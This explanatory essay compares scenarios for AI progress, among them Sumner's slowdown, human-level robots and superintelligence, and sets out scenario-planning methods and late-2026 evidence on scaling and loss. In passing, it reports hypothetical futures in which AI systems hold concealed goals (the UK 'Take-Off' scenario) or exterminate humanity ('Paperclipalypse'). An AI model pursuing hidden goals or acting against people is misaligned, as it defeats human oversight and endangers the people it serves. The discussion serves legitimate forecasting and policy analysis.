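# Three scenarios for AI progress: a slowdown, human-level robots without superintelligence, and superintelligence

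## The three scenarios and the terms they use

Economists and computer scientists disagree about how far artificial intelligence (AI) will advance in the coming decades, and about what its advance would do to jobs, incomes and populations. One way to think under that much disagreement is to describe a few different futures and reason through each. The American economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, a post on his blog, asked readers to consider three:

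1. AI progress slows dramatically, "for some hard to specify reason".
2. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost everything, turns out to be impossible in the medium term, but people use AI to build billions of robots with human-level intelligence, and the robots do almost all jobs.
3. Superintelligence arrives and takes the world in a direction that Sumner cannot imagine.

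For short, these are the slowdown scenario, the human-level robots scenario and the superintelligence scenario. Sumner quotes *China steps up campaign for single people to date, marry and give birth* (2024), a Financial Times story from 25 December, so he wrote the post on or after that date, probably in early 2025.

Half of the post is about birth rates. Sumner admits that he doesn't understand either subject well, but he sees parallels between them. Both have become far more important within about five years, and over the next few generations they might change the world more than anything else. Even the middle projection is startling in both cases. The medium forecast for births already implies that many countries will lose population precipitously. AI may also affect our ability to predict birth rates, because rapid progress could make every social trend impossible to forecast. Sumner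 calls the point where forecasting fails an "event horizon", a term from the physics of black holes that one of his readers thought he had misapplied. Noah Smith discusses the same two subjects in *The dawn of the posthuman age*, on his blog Noahpinion, and expects new technology and low fertility together to change human existence.

Sumner's wariness about forecasts comes from demography. As a boy he heard a talk by Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* warned of overpopulation, and by the time Sumner was old enough to study economics, Ehrlich was clearly wrong. China's birth rate also puzzles him. It plunged before the government imposed the one-child policy in 1980, then rose and did not fall back to its 1980 level until 1993. Births dropped steeply a couple of years after the policy ended in 2015. Sumner remarks that someone who saw only the graph might guess that China had been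 trying to raise births. So he instinctively distrusts the current alarm about low fertility, though he concedes that he can find no logical reason why the pessimists are wrong.

He says many people in Silicon Valley regard the human-level robots scenario as pessimistic, but he finds it "almost insanely optimistic", since everyone in it might live roughly as billionaires do. This treats how much the robots would produce and who would receive it as one question, but the scenario as he states it includes only the abundance. With robots doing all the work, he says, people with endless amusements might have fewer children, or technology might make raising children so cheap and pleasant that large families became the centre of life. He argues that governments should not set fiscal policy in the expectation of AI riches, which he likens to counting on a lottery win. He is inclined to think superintelligence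 may not be possible in the near or even the medium term, but he asks what happens if he is wrong.

Sumner attaches no dates or probabilities to the three futures. They are scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of ways the future could go that planners use to test their plans. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability attached. Sumner's lean against early superintelligence is a mild forecast. A conditional forecast estimates an outcome, such as economic growth, assuming a given scenario comes true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises planners to concentrate on plausible and consequential scenarios and to argue less over precise probabilities.

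### Minds, bodies and jobs

Human-level AI is a loose term for a system about as good as a competent person at the tasks in question. It has to be loose because machine skill is uneven. A program can beat every human at chess and still be unable to clear a table. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) must also handle a wide range of tasks. The economist Anton Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, defines it as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human being can. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that performs tasks, and bundles of tasks, better than the vast majority of current workers, especially white-collar workers whose jobs are not very physical.

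Neither definition requires a body. An AGI in Korinek's sense could design a heating system and explain every step of fitting it, but a plumber would still have to do the work. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, and AI can control it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones asks what happens if AI can do every cognitive task a human can, and AI with advanced robots can do every physical one.

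Full automation, as used here, is close to that condition but adds a requirement about cost. It means that machines can do every mental and physical task the economy needs, at or below the cost of human labor. For example, plumbing has not been automated if having a robot install a boiler costs ten times a plumber's fee, even if the robot does the job perfectly.

Writers shift between the narrower and wider senses of AGI, and the shift can matter a lot. Korinek defines AGI by intellectual tasks, but in his scenarios it performs all human work tasks and so devalues labour. This result follows from his definition only if capable robots arrive at the same time as AI that can do the intellectual tasks, or soon after.

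Superintelligence also requires breadth. A chess program is superhuman at chess, but it isn't superintelligent because it can't do anything else. Sumner doesn't define the word in his post on fertility, and his remark that he cannot imagine the result applies more to the general direction of the world than to every detail. In another post, *The artificial macroeconomist*, he asks what a superintelligence could contribute to his own field and supposes that the basic framework of aggregate supply and demand would survive.

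### Two dimensions

The three scenarios differ both in how capable the AI is and in how much of the world's work machines do, so a single scale from less AI to more doesn't fully describe them.

In the slowdown scenario, the minds stay near the level they had reached when progress slowed, short of full AGI. Automation is partial but can keep increasing, because firms can spend years learning to use existing systems. In the human-level robots scenario, the minds are at human level and automation is nearly total. In the superintelligence scenario, the minds are far above human level, but Sumner does not say how much of the work they do. Presumably they would eventually do nearly all of it, but factories take time to build, so many people could still be working as electricians for a while after very powerful minds exist.

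The dimensions are worth keeping apart for several reasons. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), pointed out that the best-known measurements of AI progress, from the evaluation group METR, come mainly from software engineering. He thought it unclear whether robotics follows a similar exponential curve, and added that manufacturing robots at scale would be a further problem even if it does. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), takes seriously the prospect of AI that improves itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Korinek expects that societies may also choose to keep people on as priests, judges or lawmakers after machines could do the work, and he thinks such "nostalgic" jobs could sustain demand for human labour permanently.

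The dimensions are not independent. Smarter AI would presumably help design better robots and cheaper factories, so a period with superintelligence but little automation might be short. People disagree about how long it would last, and placing the scenarios on a single line implicitly assumes an answer.

Sumner's middle scenario requires human-level AI, billions of working robots, and a limit that keeps superintelligence out of reach for a good while. Any one of these conditions could fail without the others. For example, human-level AI with few robots would fit none of his three scenarios. Sumner rules out superintelligence only for the medium term, and he doesn't say how many years that is, so the human-level robots scenario could turn out to be a stage on the way to the superintelligence scenario.

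### Similar sets of scenarios

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Barak, divides the future differently, into five scenarios. Its format comes from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo on five possible worlds in the theory of computation. In AI-Fizzle, progress in AI stalls, perhaps because the cost of making it reliable rises too fast, and its history resembles that of nuclear power. In Futurama, AI remains a tool and brings change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, largely for the good. AI-Dystopia starts from similar technical assumptions but ends in mass surveillance, large job losses and a tiny rich elite. In the last two worlds, AI improves itself without human help. It treats people benevolently in Singularia and wipes them out through hostility or indifference in Paperclipalypse.

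Korinek's three scenarios differ in whether and when AGI arrives. In business as usual, displaced workers move into new and on average more productive jobs. In the baseline scenario AGI takes 20 years, and in the aggressive scenario it takes five. The split depends on whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of the tasks the human brain can master. If there is no limit, workers can keep moving to harder tasks as machines take over the easier ones. If there is one, machines eventually reach it and workers have no harder tasks to move to. In December 2023, Korinek gave each scenario a probability above 10%.

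Karger and colleagues made their scenarios more concrete because they wrote them for a survey. All three describe what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can assist in any home or factory in the world. A capability counts only if the AI matches today's human workers on cost and reliability. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios concerned capability and not adoption, which could lag because of regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating new systems.

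| Set | Nearest to the slowdown | Nearest to human-level robots | Nearest to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak | AI-Fizzle | Futurama, AI-Dystopia | Singularia, Paperclipalypse |
| Korinek | Business as usual | AGI in 20 years, AGI in five years | None |
| Karger and colleagues | Slow | Moderate in part, rapid | Rapid in part |

The scenarios match only roughly, and the match is worst in the middle column. AI in Futurama does many of the tasks of human experts, which falls well short of doing almost all jobs. Korinek's AGI paths come closest to Sumner's robots, but they stop when AGI arrives and leave open what the machines become afterwards. The rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues already includes AI researchers that do years of work in months or days, which is hard to describe as human-level. None of the other sets includes a world where machines take over nearly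 all the work and then stay at human-level intelligence.

Aaronson and Barak also sort their worlds by how things turn out for people, and they observe that some people might call a given future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia. Sumner doesn't divide his scenarios this way. His third covers both Singularia and Paperclipalypse, although he mentions that some experts expect human extinction. Aaronson and Barak think humanity could end up in a mixture of their worlds or move from one to another. Sumner's scenarios aren't mutually exclusive either, since a slowdown can end. Impagliazzo's worlds were exclusive because they corresponded to mathematical conjectures, so exactly one of them has always been the true one.

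### The starting point in December 2026

AI has improved a lot since Sumner wrote. It now often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it has proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades. Aaronson and Barak listed the ability to prove hard theorems among the features of Futurama, and AI now has that ability. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Eva Vivalt (2026) found that language models given researchers' advance plans for 39 papers could predict the size of economic interventions' effects with small errors. She adds that AI has been forecasting geopolitical events better than humans.

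Economists' expectations vary. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, reports that the economists who answered between October 2025 and February 2026 gave the moderate scenario an average probability of 47% and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for the slow one. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports a warning from Korinek, who now leads research at the AI company Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) expects either that superintelligent agents will emerge and AI will take over the economy, or that a few fields such as coding and mathematics will change radically and others hardly at all. In late November he found the second outcome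 slightly more plausible, but added that no one can tell for sure.

Little of this evidence concerns robots, so it bears mostly on the first dimension. It also changes what a slowdown would mean, because a stall now would leave the world with far more capable machines than a stall in early 2025 would have.

The slowdown scenario comes true if AI progress does not continue to human level. The middle scenario requires that it does, and that robots keep up. Whether superintelligence follows depends on whether AI that can do all human work, including the work of improving AI, would go beyond that level. Agreement about the technology would not settle how fast output would grow in each scenario, who would receive the income, or what would happen to births, ageing and public debt. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed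 about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would come.

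## How scenario planning treats uncertainty

An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but it can estimate how many will from past fires. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called this measurable kind of uncertainty "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for the kind nobody can measure. The arrival of human-level AI is uncertain in Knight's sense, because there are no past cases to count.

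Planners call uncertainty deep when people also disagree about what the possible outcomes are. The insurer knows that each house will either burn or not. Sumner cannot imagine where superintelligence would take the world, so he cannot list the outcomes or judge how likely each one is. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) recommends scenarios for this situation because, it argues, neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve deep uncertainty. Data can still narrow it, because a new measurement sometimes rules out a scenario.

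### From nuclear war to the oil crisis

Scenario planning began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. The consultant Stephen Millett writes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009) that the strategist Herman Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), Kahn defined a scenario as an attempt to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". He thought that writing out such a sequence forces analysts to deal with details they could easily avoid in the abstract. He denied that scenarios were predictive. He thought they should be plausible, but that planners should not consider only the most plausible ones, because events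 that most observers would have found implausible keep happening.

Pierre Wack took the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalled that his first attempt, for Shell's French company, combined two obvious uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting scenarios were no help, because each pointed to a simple strategy that conflicted with the others.

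Wack concluded that planners first had to separate what is uncertain from what is predetermined, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows about it can foresee a flood downstream at Benares some days later. Sumner's two subjects are ageing and AI. Much of the ageing of the next few decades is predetermined, because everyone who will retire in 2050 has already been born, but the course of AI is not.

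Wack's team then studied the oil-producing countries one by one. None had both large reserves and a use for much more revenue, so none had a good reason to pump as much as the oil companies' forecasts required. The team concluded that a steep price rise was coming, though it could not say when. In its 1972 scenarios, the team placed the disruption in 1975, but the oil crisis began in the autumn of 1973.

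To persuade managers who expected growth to continue as usual, the team also wrote a "three-miracles" scenario describing what that growth would require. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil region, producers would have to deplete their oil to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, since there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each region. If the regions were independent, the chance of success in just three of them would be under 3%.

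### How governments build a set

The UK Government Office for Science quickly prepared its first set of AI scenarios for an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and published them in 2025. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the four stages of building them, which drew on more than 70 experts.

1. The team listed 27 factors that were both important and uncertain, such as whether people can interpret what AI models are doing, and how much conflict there is in the world. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access to AI systems, safety, how widely people use AI, and global cooperation.
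2. For each one it described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and responds only when people call on it. At the high end there is an early AGI that acts without human input, including in the physical world.
3. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and looked for pairs that could not sensibly occur together. Rejecting a single pair removes eight of the 32 combinations at once. Thirteen survived, and experts voted to choose the five that were most diverse and informative.
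4. The team wrote a full story for each of the five and put back the intermediate values that it had left out earlier for simplicity. In "AI Disappoints", for example, capability has the lowest score on a five-point scale, while safety scores four.

The consistency tests remove incoherent scenarios, but the vote doesn't select for likelihood. The team also left out any largely benign future because it wanted the scenarios to stress-test policies. Anyone who treated the five scenarios as a fair sample of possible futures would be too pessimistic.

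The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did the same on a larger scale for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. They dropped the cases in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They found the cases with misuse more useful to policymakers, though they did not think the dropped cases unlikely.

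The 2026 update of the UK scenarios keeps the method and adds a sixth uncertainty by separating job losses from AI use. It scores each uncertainty from one to five, relative to the present, so even a capability score of one means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. The five new scenarios follow three capability trajectories.

| AI capability by 2030 | Scenario | What distinguishes it |
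|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited use of AI and little disruption |
| The same | Open Frontier | Freely available models nearly match the best, with more job losses and more misuse |
| Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear |
| The same | Transformation Economy | Large job losses, with much of the profit going abroad |
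| Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | An arms race and AI systems with concealed goals |

In the UK set, the first two trajectories each lead to two quite different societies. Sumner attaches one society to each level of technology, which makes his set easier to remember but makes it harder to see how much depends on things other than technology. Robots also come later in the UK set than in his middle scenario. Even in the Transformation Economy scenario, large-scale automation of physical work lags behind automation of mental work and becomes increasingly likely only by 2040.

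*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), took a simpler approach. It mainly varied the speed of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rated each case on nine indicators of ability, from language to handling objects, using a scale where five is roughly human level. It also added variants in which some abilities advance faster than others, including one where AI stays digital and another where it becomes superintelligent.

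The paper assigns no probabilities, on the grounds that the uncertainty is too great. The nine technical experts interviewed for it all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, but when asked what they expected for 2030, they described something between slower and continued progress. So the paper does contain a judgement of likelihood, in words.

The stalled scenario, one of the four, was out of date when it was published. In it, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that take a person about four hours, at least half the time. The UK office cites a measurement of about 12 hours by the same standard in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Hobbs and colleagues used information only up to October 2025. AI could still stall, but at a higher level than they described.

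### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Practitioners have argued since the 1970s about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Millett recounts that Ian Wilson's team at General Electric gave its scenarios intuitive probabilities. Wack refused to, and Wilson later came to agree with him. Their followers argue that a number looks more precise than the judgement behind it. They also fear that managers who see one scenario labelled most likely will plan only for that one, even though a less likely scenario could hurt them more. Finally, teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on how probable it is.

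The followers usually advise treating all the scenarios as equally likely, but this also assigns probabilities, and poor ones. Four scenarios would have 25% each, and if the team split one of them in two, each of the five would have 20%, although nothing in the world had changed. Wack also relied on likelihoods. He called the scenarios with an oil crisis the most likely outcome and used the 30% estimate to discredit the alternative.

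Millett favours probabilities when a team has the time and training to use them. In his experience, people given several supposedly equal scenarios tend to choose the one they find most interesting, which often reflects company culture and wishful thinking. Having to assign probabilities makes them explain their reasons. His own method starts with as many as 24 factors and gives each possible outcome a starting probability. Experts judge how much each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others, and software then finds the combinations that occur most often. He had sold this kind of work for decades, so he had a financial interest in recommending it. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes having an AI model play the role of the experts, partly because people rarely stress-test scenarios they have built in the conventional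 way.

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. But detail also makes a scenario easier to picture, and people tend to mistake this for likelihood. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found this error even among professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The typical answer was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, although the first event includes every case of the second. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw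 only one of the statements, so nobody could have taken the first to mean a break without an invasion.

People could make the same error about Sumner's middle scenario, because it needs several things to be true together. Suppose someone assigns a 60% chance to human-level AI by some date, a 60% chance to billions of robots if such AI exists, and a 60% chance to a ceiling below superintelligence if both happen. Each part looks more likely than not, but the whole scenario has a probability of only about 22%.

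Splitting an outcome into parts can cause the opposite problem. Someone might put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Asked separately about a slowdown caused mainly by a shortage of chips, a shortage of data, a collapse in investment or government restrictions, the same person might give each a 12% chance, for a total of 48%. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described experiments in which specialists on Canada and Japan worked through detailed scenarios for those countries, then gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded specialists were especially prone to this, perhaps because they were more willing to take each scenario seriously. Researchers who later trained people for forecasting tournaments warned them against the same mistake.

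These findings are a reason not to judge how likely a story is by how vivid it is, but the stories can still be useful. Some of the analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. If so, the lower estimate was partly a failure of imagination, which scenarios are meant to correct. The wording of the question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the error much less often when they estimate a count, such as how many cases out of 100, than when they judge a single probability.

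It therefore seems sensible to give probabilities only to plain statements, such as "AI will match most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030", and to use the full story for testing plans. A planner can ask what would happen to a pension scheme or a hospital budget in the UK team's Slow Burn scenario, which includes a market correction in 2028, without deciding how likely that exact story is. In 1973, for example, Wack's team used two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil crisis came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. A conditional forecast combines the two uses by taking the scenario as given and estimating one result.

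### The evidence that scenarios improve decisions

The best-known evidence on scenario planning comes from Shell. The introduction to Wack's article credits the scenarios with preparing managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. It adds that in 1981, when other companies were stockpiling oil after the Iran-Iraq war began, Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. An article in Harvard Business Review (2013) cautioned that Shell's method was never really about prediction, so the better test is whether managers acted differently.

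By that test, Wack's first efforts disappointed him. Months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) add in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that the scenarios became established only after Shell had also trained its staff, improved coordination and redesigned its whole planning system. It is hard to say how much of any later success came from the scenarios rather than the other changes. Napier Collyns, who had worked on the scenarios at Shell, complained in the magazine strategy+business that elsewhere, years of research had shrunk to workshops of three or four days, after which people went back to business as usual.

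All of this is testimony, much of it from people who ran the exercises, and we can't compare Shell with an identical company that did without them. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art of re-perceiving*, observed that Wack's articles were among the most frequently cited in the field but that empirical research following them up was lacking. The UK office says that departments across government have used its first AI scenarios and that they are in regular demand. That is evidence that officials find the scenarios useful, but it doesn't show whether their policies improved.

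The evidence for training people in probability is stronger. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) used a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments to test a course that took less than an hour. People who took it were 6 to 11% more accurate than a control group, measured by the squared gap between forecast and outcome. However, the tournament questions were relatively short-range, and Sumner is asking about decades.

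There is also a little evidence about forecasts made decades ahead. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock's team scored judgements that forecasters had made in 1988 and 1997 and that nobody could fully check until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The team chose topics that change slowly and have known causes, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. AI has neither property, so the study is weak support for long-range probabilities about it.

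### Three tests of Sumner's set

Before using Sumner's scenarios, a planner can ask whether they overlap, whether they cover all the possibilities, and whether they call for different actions.

The scenarios as written don't exclude one another, because the world could pass through all three. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expect something like this, with fairly slow progress until 2030 and human-level AI in a later decade. The UK office says its own scenarios can also overlap and turn into one another. This does no harm when people use scenarios only to test plans, but the probabilities of overlapping scenarios need not add up to 100%. Fixing a date largely solves this problem, because at the end of 2046, say, AI will either have reached a given level or not, whatever happens afterwards.

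A bigger weakness is that the scenarios leave out some possibilities. The gaps appear in a small version of the UK method that combines three levels of machine intelligence with two levels of automation.

| Level of AI at the chosen date | People still do much of the work | Machines do nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Short of human level | Slowdown | Not covered |
| Human level | Not covered | Human-level robots |
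| Far above human level | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |

A planner might dismiss the gap at the top right as incoherent, since it is hard to see how machines could do nearly every job without being as capable as people. The other gap is much more serious, because Sumner's set omits a future in which AI matches most people at desk work while robots lag behind, which is close to the UK office's middle trajectory.

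Sumner's first scenario, a dramatic slowdown in AI progress, also omits the case where AI keeps improving at its present pace but is still short of human level on the chosen date. Defining the scenario as "AI remains short of human level", for whatever reason, would cover that case.

The choice of scenarios depends on who is using them. When the UK's health department adapted the official scenarios, it kept only the three with advanced AI because it mainly wanted to know how the country would deploy and govern such systems. This was a reasonable way to save effort, but an exercise without a slow scenario cannot show whether a plan would fail if AI advances less than expected.

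The difference between Sumner's first two scenarios matters to a finance ministry because only the second might bring enough growth to ease the public debt. The superintelligence scenario is much less useful for planning because it includes both extraordinary wealth and human extinction, which a government would prepare for in very different ways. It should be split into at least two scenarios. Some policies may make sense in all of them, and the ministry could adopt those without first deciding which future is coming.

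### Combining the scenarios into one forecast

Suppose a forecaster has redefined the three scenarios so that exactly one must hold over the next twenty years. She gives each a probability and then estimates how fast the economy would grow in that scenario. All the figures here are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Scenario | Probability | Growth per year | Size of economy after 20 years (today = 1) | Probability × size |
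|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 55% | 2% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Human-level robots | 30% | 8% | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Superintelligence | 15% | 20% | 38.3 | 5.8 |

The combined forecast is the sum of the last column. On average, she expects an economy about eight times its present size.

None of her scenarios produces an economy close to the eightfold average. She thinks it more likely than not that output will grow by only about half. She gives superintelligence a probability of 15%, but it accounts for more than 70% of the average. Sumner's objection to budgeting for a lottery win applies here, because by her estimates a government that borrowed in expectation of an eightfold expansion would be in trouble more than half the time.

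The result also depends on what she averages. If she averages the growth rates, she gets 6.5% a year, which would make the economy only about three and a half times as large after twenty years. Averaging the final sizes gives a larger result, because compounding makes the fastest scenario count for far more.

The forecaster's estimate of growth under superintelligence affects the average most, and it is the number she has the least basis for. If she raises it from 20% to 25% a year and changes nothing else, the average rises from eight times today's economy to about fifteen. Readers can see how much the average depends on this estimate if she also reports the probability of each scenario and the growth estimate for each. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents for both probabilities and conditional estimates, which let them see where the experts disagreed.

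## The case for a slowdown

Sumner gives no cause for his slowdown, and people who expect one mean different things by the word. Some think AI's capabilities will stop improving, which is the case Sumner's wording describes. Others think AI will keep improving but will spread through the economy so slowly that most jobs change little for decades. Voters, governments or the AI companies themselves might also hold it back. A finance ministry might be unable to tell these cases apart for years, because none of them would bring in much extra tax revenue. But if capabilities stall, better AI won't exist until someone finds a way to improve it. If firms are merely slow to adopt AI, or a political limit restrains it, far more capable machines may already be available, and the slowdown could end abruptly.

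### Limits on capability

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage they call pretraining. They track its errors with a number called loss. If the model gave a probability of p to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln p, and the average over a long text is the model's overall loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls smoothly but slowly as developers use more computing power, C:

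loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Steady improvement from scale alone therefore requires inputs that keep multiplying, and the case for a slowdown is that at least one of those inputs can't keep growing that way.

Money is the simplest example. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost triples every year. In seven years, a run would cost about $2.2 trillion, or roughly 7% of current annual US GDP. Investors would presumably stop well before that unless AI were already earning enormous sums.

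Energy and chips may run short too. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) judged these the tightest physical limits, but concluded that by 2030 developers could probably still train a model using 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the recent trend in training compute to last until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt data centre campuses for a single AI company would be complete. Continuing the trend after that requires a much larger campus at each step.

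The supply of text is also finite. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. How much this matters depends on where past progress came from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for the largest models, a shortage of good data would slow progress more than a shortage of ideas. However, the models they trained were tiny by current standards, and some of the gain from better data came from selecting and cleaning text, which developers can keep doing after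 new text runs out.

Better algorithms can only partly make up for scarce computing power, because many of them work best at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, the benefit of such techniques would stop growing too. Davidson accepts this logic but guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

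None of these limits seems to constrain progress yet. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are about 2 × 10^25, so three years of progress took less than a fivefold increase in training computation for most of these models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, although he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

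Another argument for a slowdown is that the industry's recent gains can be made only once. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. They have expanded this stage enormously since 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If both companies sped up because they adopted the same technique at different times, neither has a reason to expect a second doubling.

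METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. But the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling.

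Two months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. Progress on three of four measures, including METR's, had sped up since reasoning models appeared in 2024. None of the eight curves levelled off, so the comparison did not test an S-curve directly, but it would be odd for progress to speed up just after passing its peak rate. The gains were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

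### The evidence from late 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data that companies normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of the company's 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

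In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR by plotting each model's loss against its release date and fitting two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit put the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

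METR puts the multiple between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. The multiple is large partly because the earlier fall was slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A LessWrong user offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up, and the curve should flatten.

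The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample was small. But Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, has also fallen faster in 2026, so a quirk of OpenAI's sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The change at Anthropic is less clear, though, as one would expect if OpenAI had more catching up to do.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, the loss trend bent sharply, but the broad capability indexes kept by Epoch AI and METR showed no matching break.

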